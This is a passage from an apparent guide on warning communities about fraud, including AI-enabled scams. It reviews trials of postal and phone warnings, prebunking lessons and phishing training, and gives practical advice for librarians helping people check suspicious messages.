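*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* by Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), the journal article on the trial, reports that the full campaign cut repeat payments by five percentage points (p = 0.029). Relative to the 28.6% rate in the group that received no warning, the full campaign cut repeat payments by 17.9% and the single letter cut them by 8.3%.

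An early conference abstract, *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* by DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), gave 22.4% and 8.6%, and the higher figure still circulates. The counts in the full report support the lower figures, and are consistent with a true effect of the six mailings anywhere from about half a percentage point to nine and a half percentage points.

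The benefit of the single letter is unproven, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. The trial also did not clearly show that six mailings work better than one. It had fewer households than its designers wanted, because scam mail fell during the pandemic and a monitoring post at a New York airport was often vacant. Small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Monitoring ended about two and a half months after the last item was mailed, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

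Even at face value, the effect is modest. The inspectors had to send all six items to about 20 households to keep one of them from paying again within four months. The table also suggests that the campaign mainly deterred people who would have paid only once more. The few who paid repeatedly did not pay less often. This matters because records seized from four mail frauds show that the 9% of victims who paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the money.

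In the same records, an average of 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments, but only 20 days between payments once someone had paid 20 times. A letter sent soon after the first payment could therefore arrive before the second.

A library or a newsletter might not get the same result, because the inspectors had two advantages that neither has. They knew who had just sent money to a criminal and could prove it, because the household's envelope had come back. They also wrote with the authority of federal law enforcement, and only 20 people in the two groups that got the letter said afterwards that they had worried it was fake. In *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, a summary for staff who protect vulnerable adults, Langton and DeLiema say future research should test the approach on other kinds of fraud and on people who have not yet lost money.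 A local organization could ask the police or the postal service to put their name on a letter or to send it themselves.

The trial is somewhat reassuring about tone. Only about a third of respondents to a later survey remembered the letter, but around 85% of those who did wanted to be contacted again if they responded to another scam. About one response in ten mentioned embarrassment. Most people who remembered the letter had never talked to anyone about having sent the money, which is another reason to keep names out of warnings.

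Phone warnings have also worked, at least for a few weeks. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment with 895 people whom postal inspectors had identified as past fraud victims. Volunteers from AARP rang them and either warned them about one scam, warned them about a different one, or asked about television programmes. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer rang with a mock version of the first scam.

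According to Jensen and colleagues, warnings about the same scam and about a different one both made people less likely to go along with the scam. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while the others were more often only sceptical. But the warning about the same scam weakened between the second and fourth weeks, while the other did not. This fits with describing the current trick in detail and tying the advice to something that most scams share. It also suggests sending a reminder after two or three weeks if reports are still coming in.

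People may ignore a message on a banking site, but a volunteer's phone call gets several minutes of their attention. This gives small groups an advantage, since a congregation with 30 members who live alone can call all of them in an evening.

### How warnings get lost on the way

Most associations can't ring everyone, so they ask other bodies to pass the warning on. Police in Shiga send a crime-prevention bulletin to the 105 organisations in a citizens' council, and surveyed 47 of them about how they used it. About 80% said it was useful for their work, but only about 40% said they shared it with everyone in the organisation. Some 38% said they emailed it to all staff, and 28% said they passed a copy round.

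The gap between finding a bulletin useful and passing it on is probably larger than these figures suggest, because 58 of the organisations are missing from the survey and people tend to overstate their own diligence. More readers are lost at each later step. If 40% of organisations share a warning with everyone, half of their staff open it and half of those remember it a month later, only one person in ten will have it in mind when a scam call comes. The second and third figures are guesses, but any plausible ones give a similar result.

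The roofers' association can reduce the loss by making the relay easy to do and easy to check:

1. It writes a version of three or four lines that fits in a text message.
2. Where it has no number for the bookkeeper, it sends this to a named person at the firm, with a request to forward it.
3. It asks for a one-word reply when that person has done so.
4. After two days it rings the firms that have not replied.

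The fourth step is the one busy offices skip, and it is how they would find out that the named person has left.

Warnings can reach many people and still miss those at risk. Officers in Shiga visited 226,602 homes, about 37% of all households, to give crime-prevention advice in 2025. Among 194 fraud victims who answered a survey, three had received a visit that year. The visits may have protected people, or the officers may have mostly met people who are at home in the daytime while the criminals were calling younger people's mobiles. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. An association can at least ask everyone who reports a loss whether they had seen the warning, to learn whether it never reached them or reached them but didn't help.

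### Correcting and withdrawing

Suppose the roofers' warning said that criminals had broken into the supplier's computers, and the supplier rings on Wednesday to say this is untrue. The association should send a correction the same day by every route that carried the original, including the supplier's trade counter. The correction should open with the fact, because opening with the mistake would repeat it: "The supplier's bank details have not changed, and it has found no break-in." It should then give the advice that still holds, which is that members should ring the number on an old invoice before changing any payment details.

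A version number and a date make a warning much easier to correct. People photograph notices and forward them for months, so a reader may have both the old and the corrected version. A label such as "Warning 4, corrected 16 March" shows which one to believe.

A notice with an expiry date comes down on that date unless someone decides to keep it up. It is reasonable to take a notice down after two months without a new report. The FTC committee cites strong evidence that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, even when the later ones are new, so leaving an old poster beside the till makes people less likely to notice the next one. If the scam comes back, a new notice with a different layout and the new details will probably work better than the old one with its date extended. The association should keep the withdrawn text on file, because criminals reuse stories.

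### The fall in British impersonation losses

UK losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks the latest reductions are probably due to advertising, such as the banks' Take Five to Stop Fraud campaign, and to the warnings customers see while making a payment.

| Losses to authorised payment fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
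|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police or bank impersonation | £90.9m | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Investment scams | £109.4m | £171.7m | £107.8m | £221.5m |
| All types | £420.7m | £583.2m | £459.7m | £576.4m |

Losses did fall, and the number of cases dropped even faster, from 29,406 to 6,016. But the whole country saw the adverts, so there is no comparison group, and several other things changed in the same years. Banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the account, which makes it harder to send money to a false "safe account". Since October 2024 most of them have also had to reimburse victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop payments. That rule can't explain most of the fall, because £58 million of the £82 million drop had happened by the end of 2023. Some of the drop also reflects an unusually bad starting year, since losses were far higher in 2021 than in 2020.

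Losses to other frauds make it harder still to credit the adverts. Investment scam losses reached a record £221.5 million in 2025, and losses to purchase, romance and advance-fee scams also set records. Total losses were almost the same as in 2021. Criminals may have switched to other stories as the first became harder to use, in which case the messaging protected some people but led them to target others. UK Finance cautions that victims can take years to recognise an investment scam, so some of the 2025 cases began earlier.

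UK Finance's explanation is that people who believe in an investment go ahead regardless of warnings. If so, messaging may have helped against impostors, whose story the target can disprove with a phone call, but may do little against an offer the target wants to be true. UK Finance also has an interest in the question, since its members paid for the campaign and it argues that technology and telecoms companies should now do more.

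### Testing a warning, and what a small group can count

A randomised test would settle such arguments, but few organisations are large enough to run one. Suppose that 5% of people without a warning lose money in the period that matters, and the organiser hopes that the warning will cut this to 3.9%, roughly the proportional fall in the early report of the postal trial. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is about

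(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The calculation gives about 5,500 people per group, or 11,000 in all, which is nearly everyone in a town of 12,000. If only 1% would otherwise lose money, detecting a similar proportional fall takes more than 28,000 people per group. The postal trial needed far fewer because more than a quarter of its households would otherwise have paid again.

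Testing a warning with a mock scam takes fewer people than tracking real losses, because many more people respond to a mock scam than lose money to a real one in a given month. If 40% of bookkeepers would change a supplier's bank details after a convincing call, and a warning halves that, about 80 people in each of the warned and unwarned groups are enough to detect the difference. The roofers' association would need the owners' agreement first, and it should tell the bookkeepers afterwards what happened and why.

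Without running an experiment, an association can record how many hours passed between the first report and the warning. It can also phone 20 members and ask what they would do if a supplier called with new bank details, which reveals more than asking whether they saw the notice. If 12 of the 20 say they would call the number on an old invoice, the true share among all members could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A sample this small is too imprecise to compare two wordings, but it can show when almost no members have taken in a warning.

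It also helps to record how many of the people who report a scam have already paid. The share matters more than the count. In Shiga, for example, bank staff, shop assistants and others stopped 736 fraud attempts in 2025, up from 600 the year before. But completed frauds rose from 281 to 421, so the share of recorded attempts that were stopped fell from 68.1% to 63.6%, and the money lost more than doubled.

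## Teaching people the tricks before they meet them

A warning covers one scam and goes out of date when criminals change the story, but the pressure they put on people changes much more slowly. Someone who has learned to notice when they are being rushed or told to keep a secret may resist a story that nobody has warned them about, whether it comes from a voice clone or a human mimic. Teaching people to look for flaws in AI-generated media is less useful, because five minutes of such training only raised ordinary viewers to chance at spotting AI-generated faces.

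### How inoculation works

In 1961 the American psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build up resistance to persuasion much as the body builds up resistance to a virus. He studied college students' belief in "cultural truisms", such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth, which are so widely shared that the students had probably never heard anyone attack them. By his theory, students who had seen a weak attack on such a belief, along with a rebuttal, should resist a strong attack better.

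Lessons that follow this model have up to four parts:

- A forewarning tells people that someone may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to pay attention.
- A weakened example shows the trick in a form too feeble or too absurd to fool anyone.
- A refutation explains how the trick works and how to answer it.
- Practice makes people use what they have learned, for instance by naming the trick in a new example.

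A teacher can refute one claim in advance or teach the technique behind many claims. Telling customers that no bank ever asks them to move money to a "safe account" helps only with that story. Showing them how callers use hurry and authority covers more stories, but customers then have to recognise the technique in a story they have never heard. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, note that lessons about specific content tend to have larger effects, probably because people remember them more easily. They also caution that the comparison with vaccines is limited, since a lesson protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner.

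### A ten-minute lesson on the urgent call

A librarian with ten minutes at a pensioners' lunch club could explain one trick, the invented emergency that makes people act before they check.

1. She spends a minute on the forewarning: "Sooner or later someone will ring one of you and try to rush you. It may sound like somebody you love." She doesn't mention old people or victims.
2. She reads out a call so overdone that people laugh. A grandson has crashed a submarine, needs £4,000 in gift cards within nine minutes, and begs his grandmother not to tell Grandad.
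3. She takes the call apart. The submarine is silly, but real callers do set deadlines and ask for secrecy. The deadline leaves no time to think, and the secret keeps away the person most likely to see through the story. A genuine hospital, court or bank loses nothing if you ring back in ten minutes.
4. For the last five minutes people work in pairs. One reads a call from a card, and the other practises saying aloud, "I'm going to hang up and ring you on the number I have." After each card the librarian tells them whether the call was genuine and why.

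Several of the cards should describe genuine calls: the surgery has moved an appointment, the bank wants to know whether a card payment was yours, a real grandson has missed his train. Ringing back works for these too, so nobody has to judge whether the voice is real. A librarian who brings only fake calls will teach people that every call is fake. Librarians who run out of time will usually drop the practice. They may also be tempted to play a frighteningly good voice clone, which impresses the room but gives people nothing to do.

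Librarians who want to write their own lesson can use *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, by the University of Cambridge, BBC Media Action and Google's Jigsaw unit. It assumes no knowledge of psychology.

### Games, videos and how long they last

Most inoculation experiments concern misleading news. The best-known lesson is Bad News, a free online game in which players try to win followers by spreading falsehoods. They learn six techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. More than a million people have played it, and in early studies players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing.

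Short videos can reach far more people. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues ran them as advertisements on YouTube, aimed at Americans who watched political news, and quizzed some viewers within 24 hours. Those who had seen a video recognised the trick it taught about 5 to 10% more often than a randomly chosen control group. Google has since shown similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

The effect might last longer than a day. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed 375,597 young British Instagram users a 19-second video about fearmongering that included the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". They then asked users to identify the manipulation in another headline. About 60% of those who had seen the video answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. Five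 months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

A gain of more than 20 percentage points from a 19-second video is surprisingly large, and there are several reasons to doubt it. The researchers could not fully randomise users on Instagram. They polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, and about 1% of those polled replied. Instagram allowed just one question with two possible answers, so users who had simply become more likely to see manipulation everywhere would also have scored well. Still, at $8.25 per thousand showings, a library could put such a video in front of 12,000 people for only about $100.

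Maertens and colleagues studied fading more carefully, in five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, some people read a short text explaining that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about global warming and that some campaigners misrepresent this, before reading a misleading petition that suggested the scientists disagree. People who read the petition without the text lowered their estimate of the scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. People who read the petition right after the text raised their estimate from 85% to 92%.

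The researchers repeated the tests after about nine days and about a month. In three of the experiments, one for each kind of lesson, some people also got a booster after eight or nine days, such as a repeat of the text or a new version of the game. The table gives the results as effect sizes (d), the gap between trained and untrained people in standard deviations. The average trained person does better than 58% of untrained people at d = 0.2, and better than 79% at d = 0.8.

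| Lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game, six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text and the game were about equally effective at first, but after a month only the text still had a detectable effect. Perhaps six techniques are too many to remember. How well people remembered the lesson predicted their resistance to misinformation much better than their motivation did. The most successful booster video reviewed how to spot emotional manipulation. A video that only repeated how dangerous misinformation is did hardly better than no booster.

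Maertens and colleagues also suspect that a quiz straight after the lesson works as a booster, which would help teachers because a quiz is free. A librarian who returns to the lunch club a month later should therefore ask people to recall the two signs of a false emergency instead of telling them the latest horror story.

Outside the laboratory, the effects are probably smaller than the table suggests. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested videos from a campaign that had reached over 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The study randomly assigned 19,735 people aged 45 and over to watch either one of these videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. The campaign videos improved people's judgement by only d = 0.08 to 0.38, on a test taken immediately after watching. In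 YouTube's surveys during the campaign, the average improvement was 1.5%.

These figures fit earlier research. According to Biddlestone and colleagues, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, found an average effect on discernment of d = 0.20. This modest figure mostly reflects people who had just finished the lesson, since 35 of the 42 studies measured the effect immediately.

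### Better judgement or more suspicion

People can catch more fakes through better discernment, or simply by doubting everything more.

Suppose Joan judges ten fake messages and ten genuine ones before a lesson, and rejects six of the fakes and two of the genuine ones. The table shows how two different lessons might change her answers.

| | Fakes rejected, of 10 | Genuine messages rejected, of 10 | d′ |
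|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 6 | 2 | 1.1 |
| After a lesson that sharpens her judgement | 8 | 2 | 1.7 |
| After a lesson that only makes her warier | 8 | 4 | 1.1 |

A researcher who counted only the fakes would call both lessons equally good. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on wartime radar operators, separates the two. One of its measures is

d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine messages rejected),

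where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. After the lesson that only made Joan warier, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.1, exactly what it was before.

The damage is greater in real life, where most messages are genuine. If five of the next 100 messages are fake, Joan, now warier, catches four of them instead of three, but she also rejects 38 genuine messages instead of 19. One of those may be a real fraud alert from her bank.

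Comparing average ratings of true and false items does not solve the problem either, as Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, has pointed out. A reader might rate every true headline 5 out of 7 for reliability and every false one 3, then rate them 7 and 1 after a lesson. The gap has tripled, although the reader sorted the headlines perfectly both times. Higham recommends using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

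In 2023 Higham and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian applied this method to five published studies of Bad News and a similar game. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players called more headlines false but had not become better at telling them apart. An independent experiment, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had much the same result. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected their own data on several kinds of training, also found much the same.

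Most people don't need this kind of suspicion. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries. Before any training, people were better at recognising false news than at accepting true news.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) defend the theory in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people using the critics' own kind of statistics. They found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. But a preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found no better discernment and a stricter standard for calling anything true. Paying people for correct answers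 did improve their discernment, which suggests that many mistakes come from lack of effort.

Stafford finds the supporters' analysis impressive but points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If their false headlines were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of the same experiments would not help. The choice of headlines can distort results. A study of 1,002 people in India found that Bad News improved discernment (d = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them, and the improvement disappeared. Players did not become more suspicious either. The new study was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

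The evidence is better for videos than for games. Biddlestone and colleagues paired each manipulative item with a neutral one on the same subject, and their videos did not make people rate the neutral items as more manipulative. Feedback may also help. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list, players of Bad News became more suspicious by d = 0.35, but the increase was only 0.16 for those who also did exercises with feedback. The librarian should therefore say after each card whether the call was genuine.

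Extra suspicion about fraud does little harm if people have learned to follow it with a check. Someone who doubts a genuine call and rings back loses only a few minutes, whereas a reader who doubts a true headline ends up misinformed.

### Facts about how the real thing works

Research on elections suggests what such a lesson should contain. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues compared two ways of countering false claims of voter fraud in the United States and Brazil in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025). More than 5,500 people took part, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025).

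The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One read about allies of Donald Trump who had accepted his election loss, such as Republican judges who rejected his claims. Another read an advance warning about election falsehoods, then facts about how officials keep elections secure. A control group read something unrelated.

In the American experiment, before the 2022 midterm elections, 71.8% of the control group thought that Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 76.1% of those who read about the Republicans and 75.4% of those who read the facts. Among Republican participants, reading about people from their own side raised the share from 32.5% to 43.8%, while reading the facts raised it to 38.5%. In follow-up surveys one and two months later, nearly all the effects of reading about the Republicans had become undetectable, but some effects of the facts remained.

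In Brazil, the facts did better on most measures. They reduced the share of people who believed false statements about the election from 29.4% to 23.6%, while reading about President Jair Bolsonaro's allies reduced it only to 27.3%.

A third experiment, again in the United States, tested whether the forewarning was necessary. Some people got the facts with it and some without.

| Share believing false statements about elections | Everyone | Republicans |
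|---|---|---|
| Control group | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Facts with a forewarning | 12.3% | 24.4% |
| Facts alone | 10.6% | 19.7% |

The forewarning added nothing, and among Republicans it weakened the effect. Facts alone also improved five of the six measures of trust in elections, while facts with a forewarning improved none. However, the difference between the two versions was statistically clear on only one measure. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, says in the Lucy Institute's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear a warning "can become more skeptical of the message itself."

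A fraud lesson is less politically charged, so a forewarning may do no harm in one. But the result is a reason to spend most of the ten minutes on how genuine organisations behave, such as how a court collects bail, what a bank's fraud desk will and won't ask, and how a supplier announces new account details. Knowing this helps people recognise genuine calls as well as false ones. Somebody has to check these facts for each country and keep them up to date.

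### Lessons about investment fraud

Trials about fraud are more useful here than trials about headlines, because people lose less by believing a headline than by handing over their savings. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,976 members of a nationally representative American panel. A third watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, a third read the same lesson as text, and a third got neither.

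The lesson explained five techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that everyone is buying, saying that time is short, and giving a small gift to make the person feel obliged. People then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in each of two fraudulent investments and one genuine one. Half of those who had taken the lesson got it again three months later in the other format. Everyone took another test after six months.

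| Average willingness to invest (1 to 10) | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after: no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Straight after: text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Straight after: video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| After six months: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| After six months: one lesson | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| After six months: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lesson put people off the fraudulent offers far more than the genuine one. Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had gone. A reminder preserved about a quarter of the effect without making people more wary of genuine investments, but people who received one still found the frauds more attractive than the genuine investments.

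Almost none of the benefit of the reminder went to the third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary, who most needed help. In this group, people who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money in the frauds than people who had no lesson. The video did not have this effect, which is a reason to speak a lesson aloud and not just hand out a leaflet.

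Burke and colleagues asked people to assume they had money to invest, so nobody in the trial risked any. Someone who wants to believe an offer they have actually received is harder to warn. The trial also took place in 2019, before chatbots could write a convincing pitch for each target.

### Testing people with a mock scam

A mock scam shows what people do when they don't know it's a test. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. In late 2021 they wrote to 644 people around Chicago, whose average age was 85.6, about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits. A live agent then tried to phone each person, twice if necessary.

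Of the participants, 68.5% neither answered the phone nor rang the number in the letter. Another 15.1% spoke to the agent but were sceptical, and 16.4% engaged without scepticism. The last figure overstates how many people a criminal could have robbed, because it includes people who only confirmed that they had not changed their details. But about 12% of all participants gave away personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

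Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, just over half showed no scepticism. Many of those who didn't speak to it may have been safe only because they didn't pick up the phone. The 17 who rang the number in the letter were especially vulnerable, and 12 went along with the story. A lesson should therefore cover letters that ask people to call, as well as incoming calls.

People who went along with the agent knew less about scams than those who didn't. They were no lonelier and no more trusting, whereas loneliness strongly predicted repeated fraud in the postal survey of past victims. Loneliness may matter more for being defrauded repeatedly than for being fooled once. Yu and colleagues did not teach participants about scams, so their results can't show whether more knowledge would have protected people. People who know more about scams may simply have better memory and reasoning.

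### What phishing training does at work

Many employers send mock phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to get people to click a harmful link, and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital's security staff sent each person one mock email a month. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message.

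On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, but the effect depended on the email. When the email claimed there was a problem with a login account, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with only about 1% of the trained groups. The most tempting email announced a change to the holiday policy, and 31% of the control group and 30 to 32% of the trained groups clicked on it. The difference matters for AI-enabled deception because a criminal with a chatbot can write plausible office announcements as easily as clumsy ones.

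Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results: only people who clicked saw any training, about 10% of staff in a typical round, and most of them didn't read it. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, a third closed the page at once and three quarters stayed for a minute or less. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no visible difference either. People who had finished it within the past month clicked as often as those who were more than a year behind.

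Employees who completed interactive training, which asked them questions about an example, were 19% less likely to click on a later email. They may already have been careful people, since fewer than a quarter of those who reached a training page completed it.

An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation was even less encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues found that people who saw voluntary training after clicking became more likely to click on later emails. They suggest that some may have mistaken the training page for a sign that the company had protected them. In a later, smaller study, they found that training worked no better than emails threatening consequences for the next mistake, so its main value may be to remind people that phishing exists.

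A trade association that sends its members mock invoices should keep an untrained comparison group. Click rates in the hospital ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, so an association that starts with a tempting message and ends with a dull one will see a large drop in clicks that its training didn't cause.

### A librarian or a peer in place of a screen

The lessons in these trials all reached people through a screen, and none used a voice clone. If a librarian or trained peer taught the lesson at a lunch club, people couldn't close it after ten seconds, and everyone present would get it, including those who haven't yet made a mistake. They could practise aloud and hear at once where they went wrong. People without email could take part, which matters because only 223 of the 644 people in the Chicago study had a valid email address on file. A peer may also be more persuasive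 on a sensitive subject, as the Republican judges were with Republican voters.

This kind of teaching also has practical disadvantages. A librarian teaches twenty people at a time, and the people who come to a fraud talk may already be careful. Lessons also vary, and a teacher who learned about fraud years ago may still tell people to look for spelling mistakes.

The nearest evidence is that short phone warnings from AARP volunteers made past victims less likely to go along with a mock scam. A group lesson with practice might work better or worse. Ho and colleagues also review studies in which in-person teaching raised university students' scores on security quizzes, but the gains in knowledge usually faded within months. In one workplace, employees who had failed five or more phishing tests had to take intensive training away from their inboxes, and afterwards they still clicked more than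 their colleagues. They had done worst on the tests before the training, so this doesn't show that it failed.

A library could run its own trial. Suppose it has agreed to visit twelve clubs of twenty members each. It draws lots to choose six clubs to teach in March, and teaches the other six in June. In May, a volunteer rings members of all twelve clubs with a mock emergency and records who agrees to act without ringing back. Other members should get a genuine call, for instance about a reserved book, to see whether the lesson has made people reject real messages.

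That gives 120 people in each group, but members of a club talk to one another and tend to behave alike, so the library learns less from them than it would from 120 strangers. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each club and ρ measures how alike its members are. With ρ at a plausible 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, and 120 people count as about 62. If 40% of untaught members would act on the call, the trial could reliably detect a fall to about 18%, but would often miss a smaller one. Adding six clubs would help more than adding six members to each club.

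The library should ask members in advance whether they agree to a test call in the spring, and tell them soon after the call that it was a test. Yu and colleagues planned to discuss their experiment with participants and give them a talk on fraud, but the pandemic interrupted them, and they still had not finished when they published nearly two years later. A library that left its members believing in a false emergency for that long would lose the trust that made its teaching effective.

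## Answering someone who asks whether a message is real

Even someone who practised at the lunch club will eventually get a message they can't judge alone. The FTC's *Consumer Protection Basics for Librarians* lists questions that library users ask, starting with "Is this a scam?" *How Library Science Principles Power Community AI Literacy* (Ruiz-Vazquez, 2026) describes people at reference desks asking whether an email that appears to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is genuine or an AI-written fake.

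Many people who ask whether a message is real need more than a yes or no. In the Reddit posts that Chanenson and colleagues analysed, 71 of the 75 people still deciding whether to engage wanted help making sense of the situation. Of the 186 who had already come to some harm, 136 wanted this help, 80 asked what to do next, and 47 wanted comfort or a chance to talk; some wanted more than one of these. One seller had deposited a buyer's cheque days before the buyer asked for a refund. A helper who only judges the message may miss that the person urgently needs to ring the bank.

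### Six steps for the helper

1. **Slow the person down.** "Nothing has to happen while we look at this" is a good opening. If the caller is still on the line, the person should hang up. If money has gone in the past few days, the helper should skip to the last step and return to the message later.
2. **Take the message without judgement.** The helper looks at the original, because people leave things out when they summarise, and asks what the person has already clicked, sent or said. "Why did you click on that?" makes people hide the rest.
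3. **Separate who sent it from what it claims.** A criminal can write about a real data breach, and a real friend can pass on a false investment tip.
4. **Check each through an independent source.** The helper uses no link, number or address from the message. A number on a bank card or an old bill is safer than a search result, which may lead to a scammer. Registers and callbacks can settle who the sender is. For the claim, the helper asks whoever would know if it were true.
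5. **Say how sure you are.** The answer should include what the helper checked and what remains open.
6. **Refer or report.** The bank comes first if money or account details have gone, then the police or the national fraud-reporting service.

Seigel, a branch librarian, condenses much of this into "Pause, Verify, Report" for the public in *AI Is Making Scams Harder to Spot. Here's What to Watch For*.

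The fifth step is the easiest to do badly, because a worried person wants to hear "it's fine". These wordings are more honest:

| What the helper found | What the helper can say |
|---|---|
| The real organisation, reached independently, did not send the message | "This is a fake. I rang them at ten past three and they told me so." |
| The message fits a known scam, but nobody has confirmed it | "I think this is a scam, but I haven't confirmed it. Please don't pay until they answer." |
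| The real organisation confirms that it sent the message | "They say it's theirs. Pay through the website you normally use, not through this link." |
| The helper can't tell | "I don't know. Here is who would, and you can wait until tomorrow." |

Speed matters in the last step because lost money rarely comes back. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, studied 13,082 Reddit posts about scams on older people. Of the posts that indicated whether the money was recovered, 5.5% reported full or partial recovery. The rate was 11.1% for posts that mentioned a bank or payment company and 2.2% for those that mentioned no institution. Some of that gap reflects how people paid, because someone who handed over cash may have no bank to contact.

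### An email about a tax refund

Suppose Ruth, who is 74, brings her tablet to the library one afternoon. An email with the IRS logo says that she is due a refund of $1,290 and must confirm her bank details by five o'clock. The email has no spelling mistakes and mentions her town, and Ruth is expecting a refund.

Sam, the librarian, tells Ruth they have time and asks what she has done so far. She had opened the link and typed in her name and date of birth, but stopped at the bank details. Sam writes down two questions: did the tax agency send the message, and is Ruth due $1,290?

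To check the sender, he types in the agency's web address himself and finds its statement that it doesn't make first contact by email to ask for financial information. To check the claim, Ruth calls her tax preparer on the number printed on last year's invoice and learns that her refund is $640 and is going to the account already on her return.

Sam tells Ruth that she is due a refund but that the email is almost certainly fake. He adds that he relied on the agency's website and didn't speak to anyone there. He helps her report the email to the FTC, but she types everything herself. He also suggests that she tell her bank and ask the credit bureaus to freeze her file, since a criminal now has her date of birth.

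| Sam writes in the desk log | Sam leaves out |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2.20 p.m., email | Ruth's name, address and phone number |
| Posed as the IRS, offered a refund, wanted bank details the same day | Her date of birth, her bank and the size of her real refund |
| Link opened, some personal details given, no money lost | A photo or forwarded copy of the email |
| Checked the agency's website and the tax preparer | The preparer's name |
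| Answer: almost certainly fake; referred to the FTC, the bank and the credit bureaus | Sam's opinion of how Ruth behaved |

If a similar email turns up on Thursday, a colleague can recognise it from the log and start a warning without knowing Ruth's name. If she wants a call next week to see how she is, Sam can write her number on a separate slip and shred it after the call.

Sam could easily have made the mistake of recognising the scam at a glance and just telling Ruth to delete the email. She would have gone home relieved, and nobody would have learned about the date of birth.

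### Helplines, tip lines and forums

A members' helpline has an advantage over a library because its staff know what is normal in one trade. Writer Beware, a service sponsored by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, advises authors about scams. On its blog, Strauss (2026) warns in *Book Festival Scams, Interview Fakes* about AI-driven impostors who invite authors to festivals or interviews, and notes that literary agents, publishers and major production companies don't usually cold-call authors. A specialist would ask the festival whether it sent the invitation, whereas a librarian might reassure the author after finding that the festival exists.

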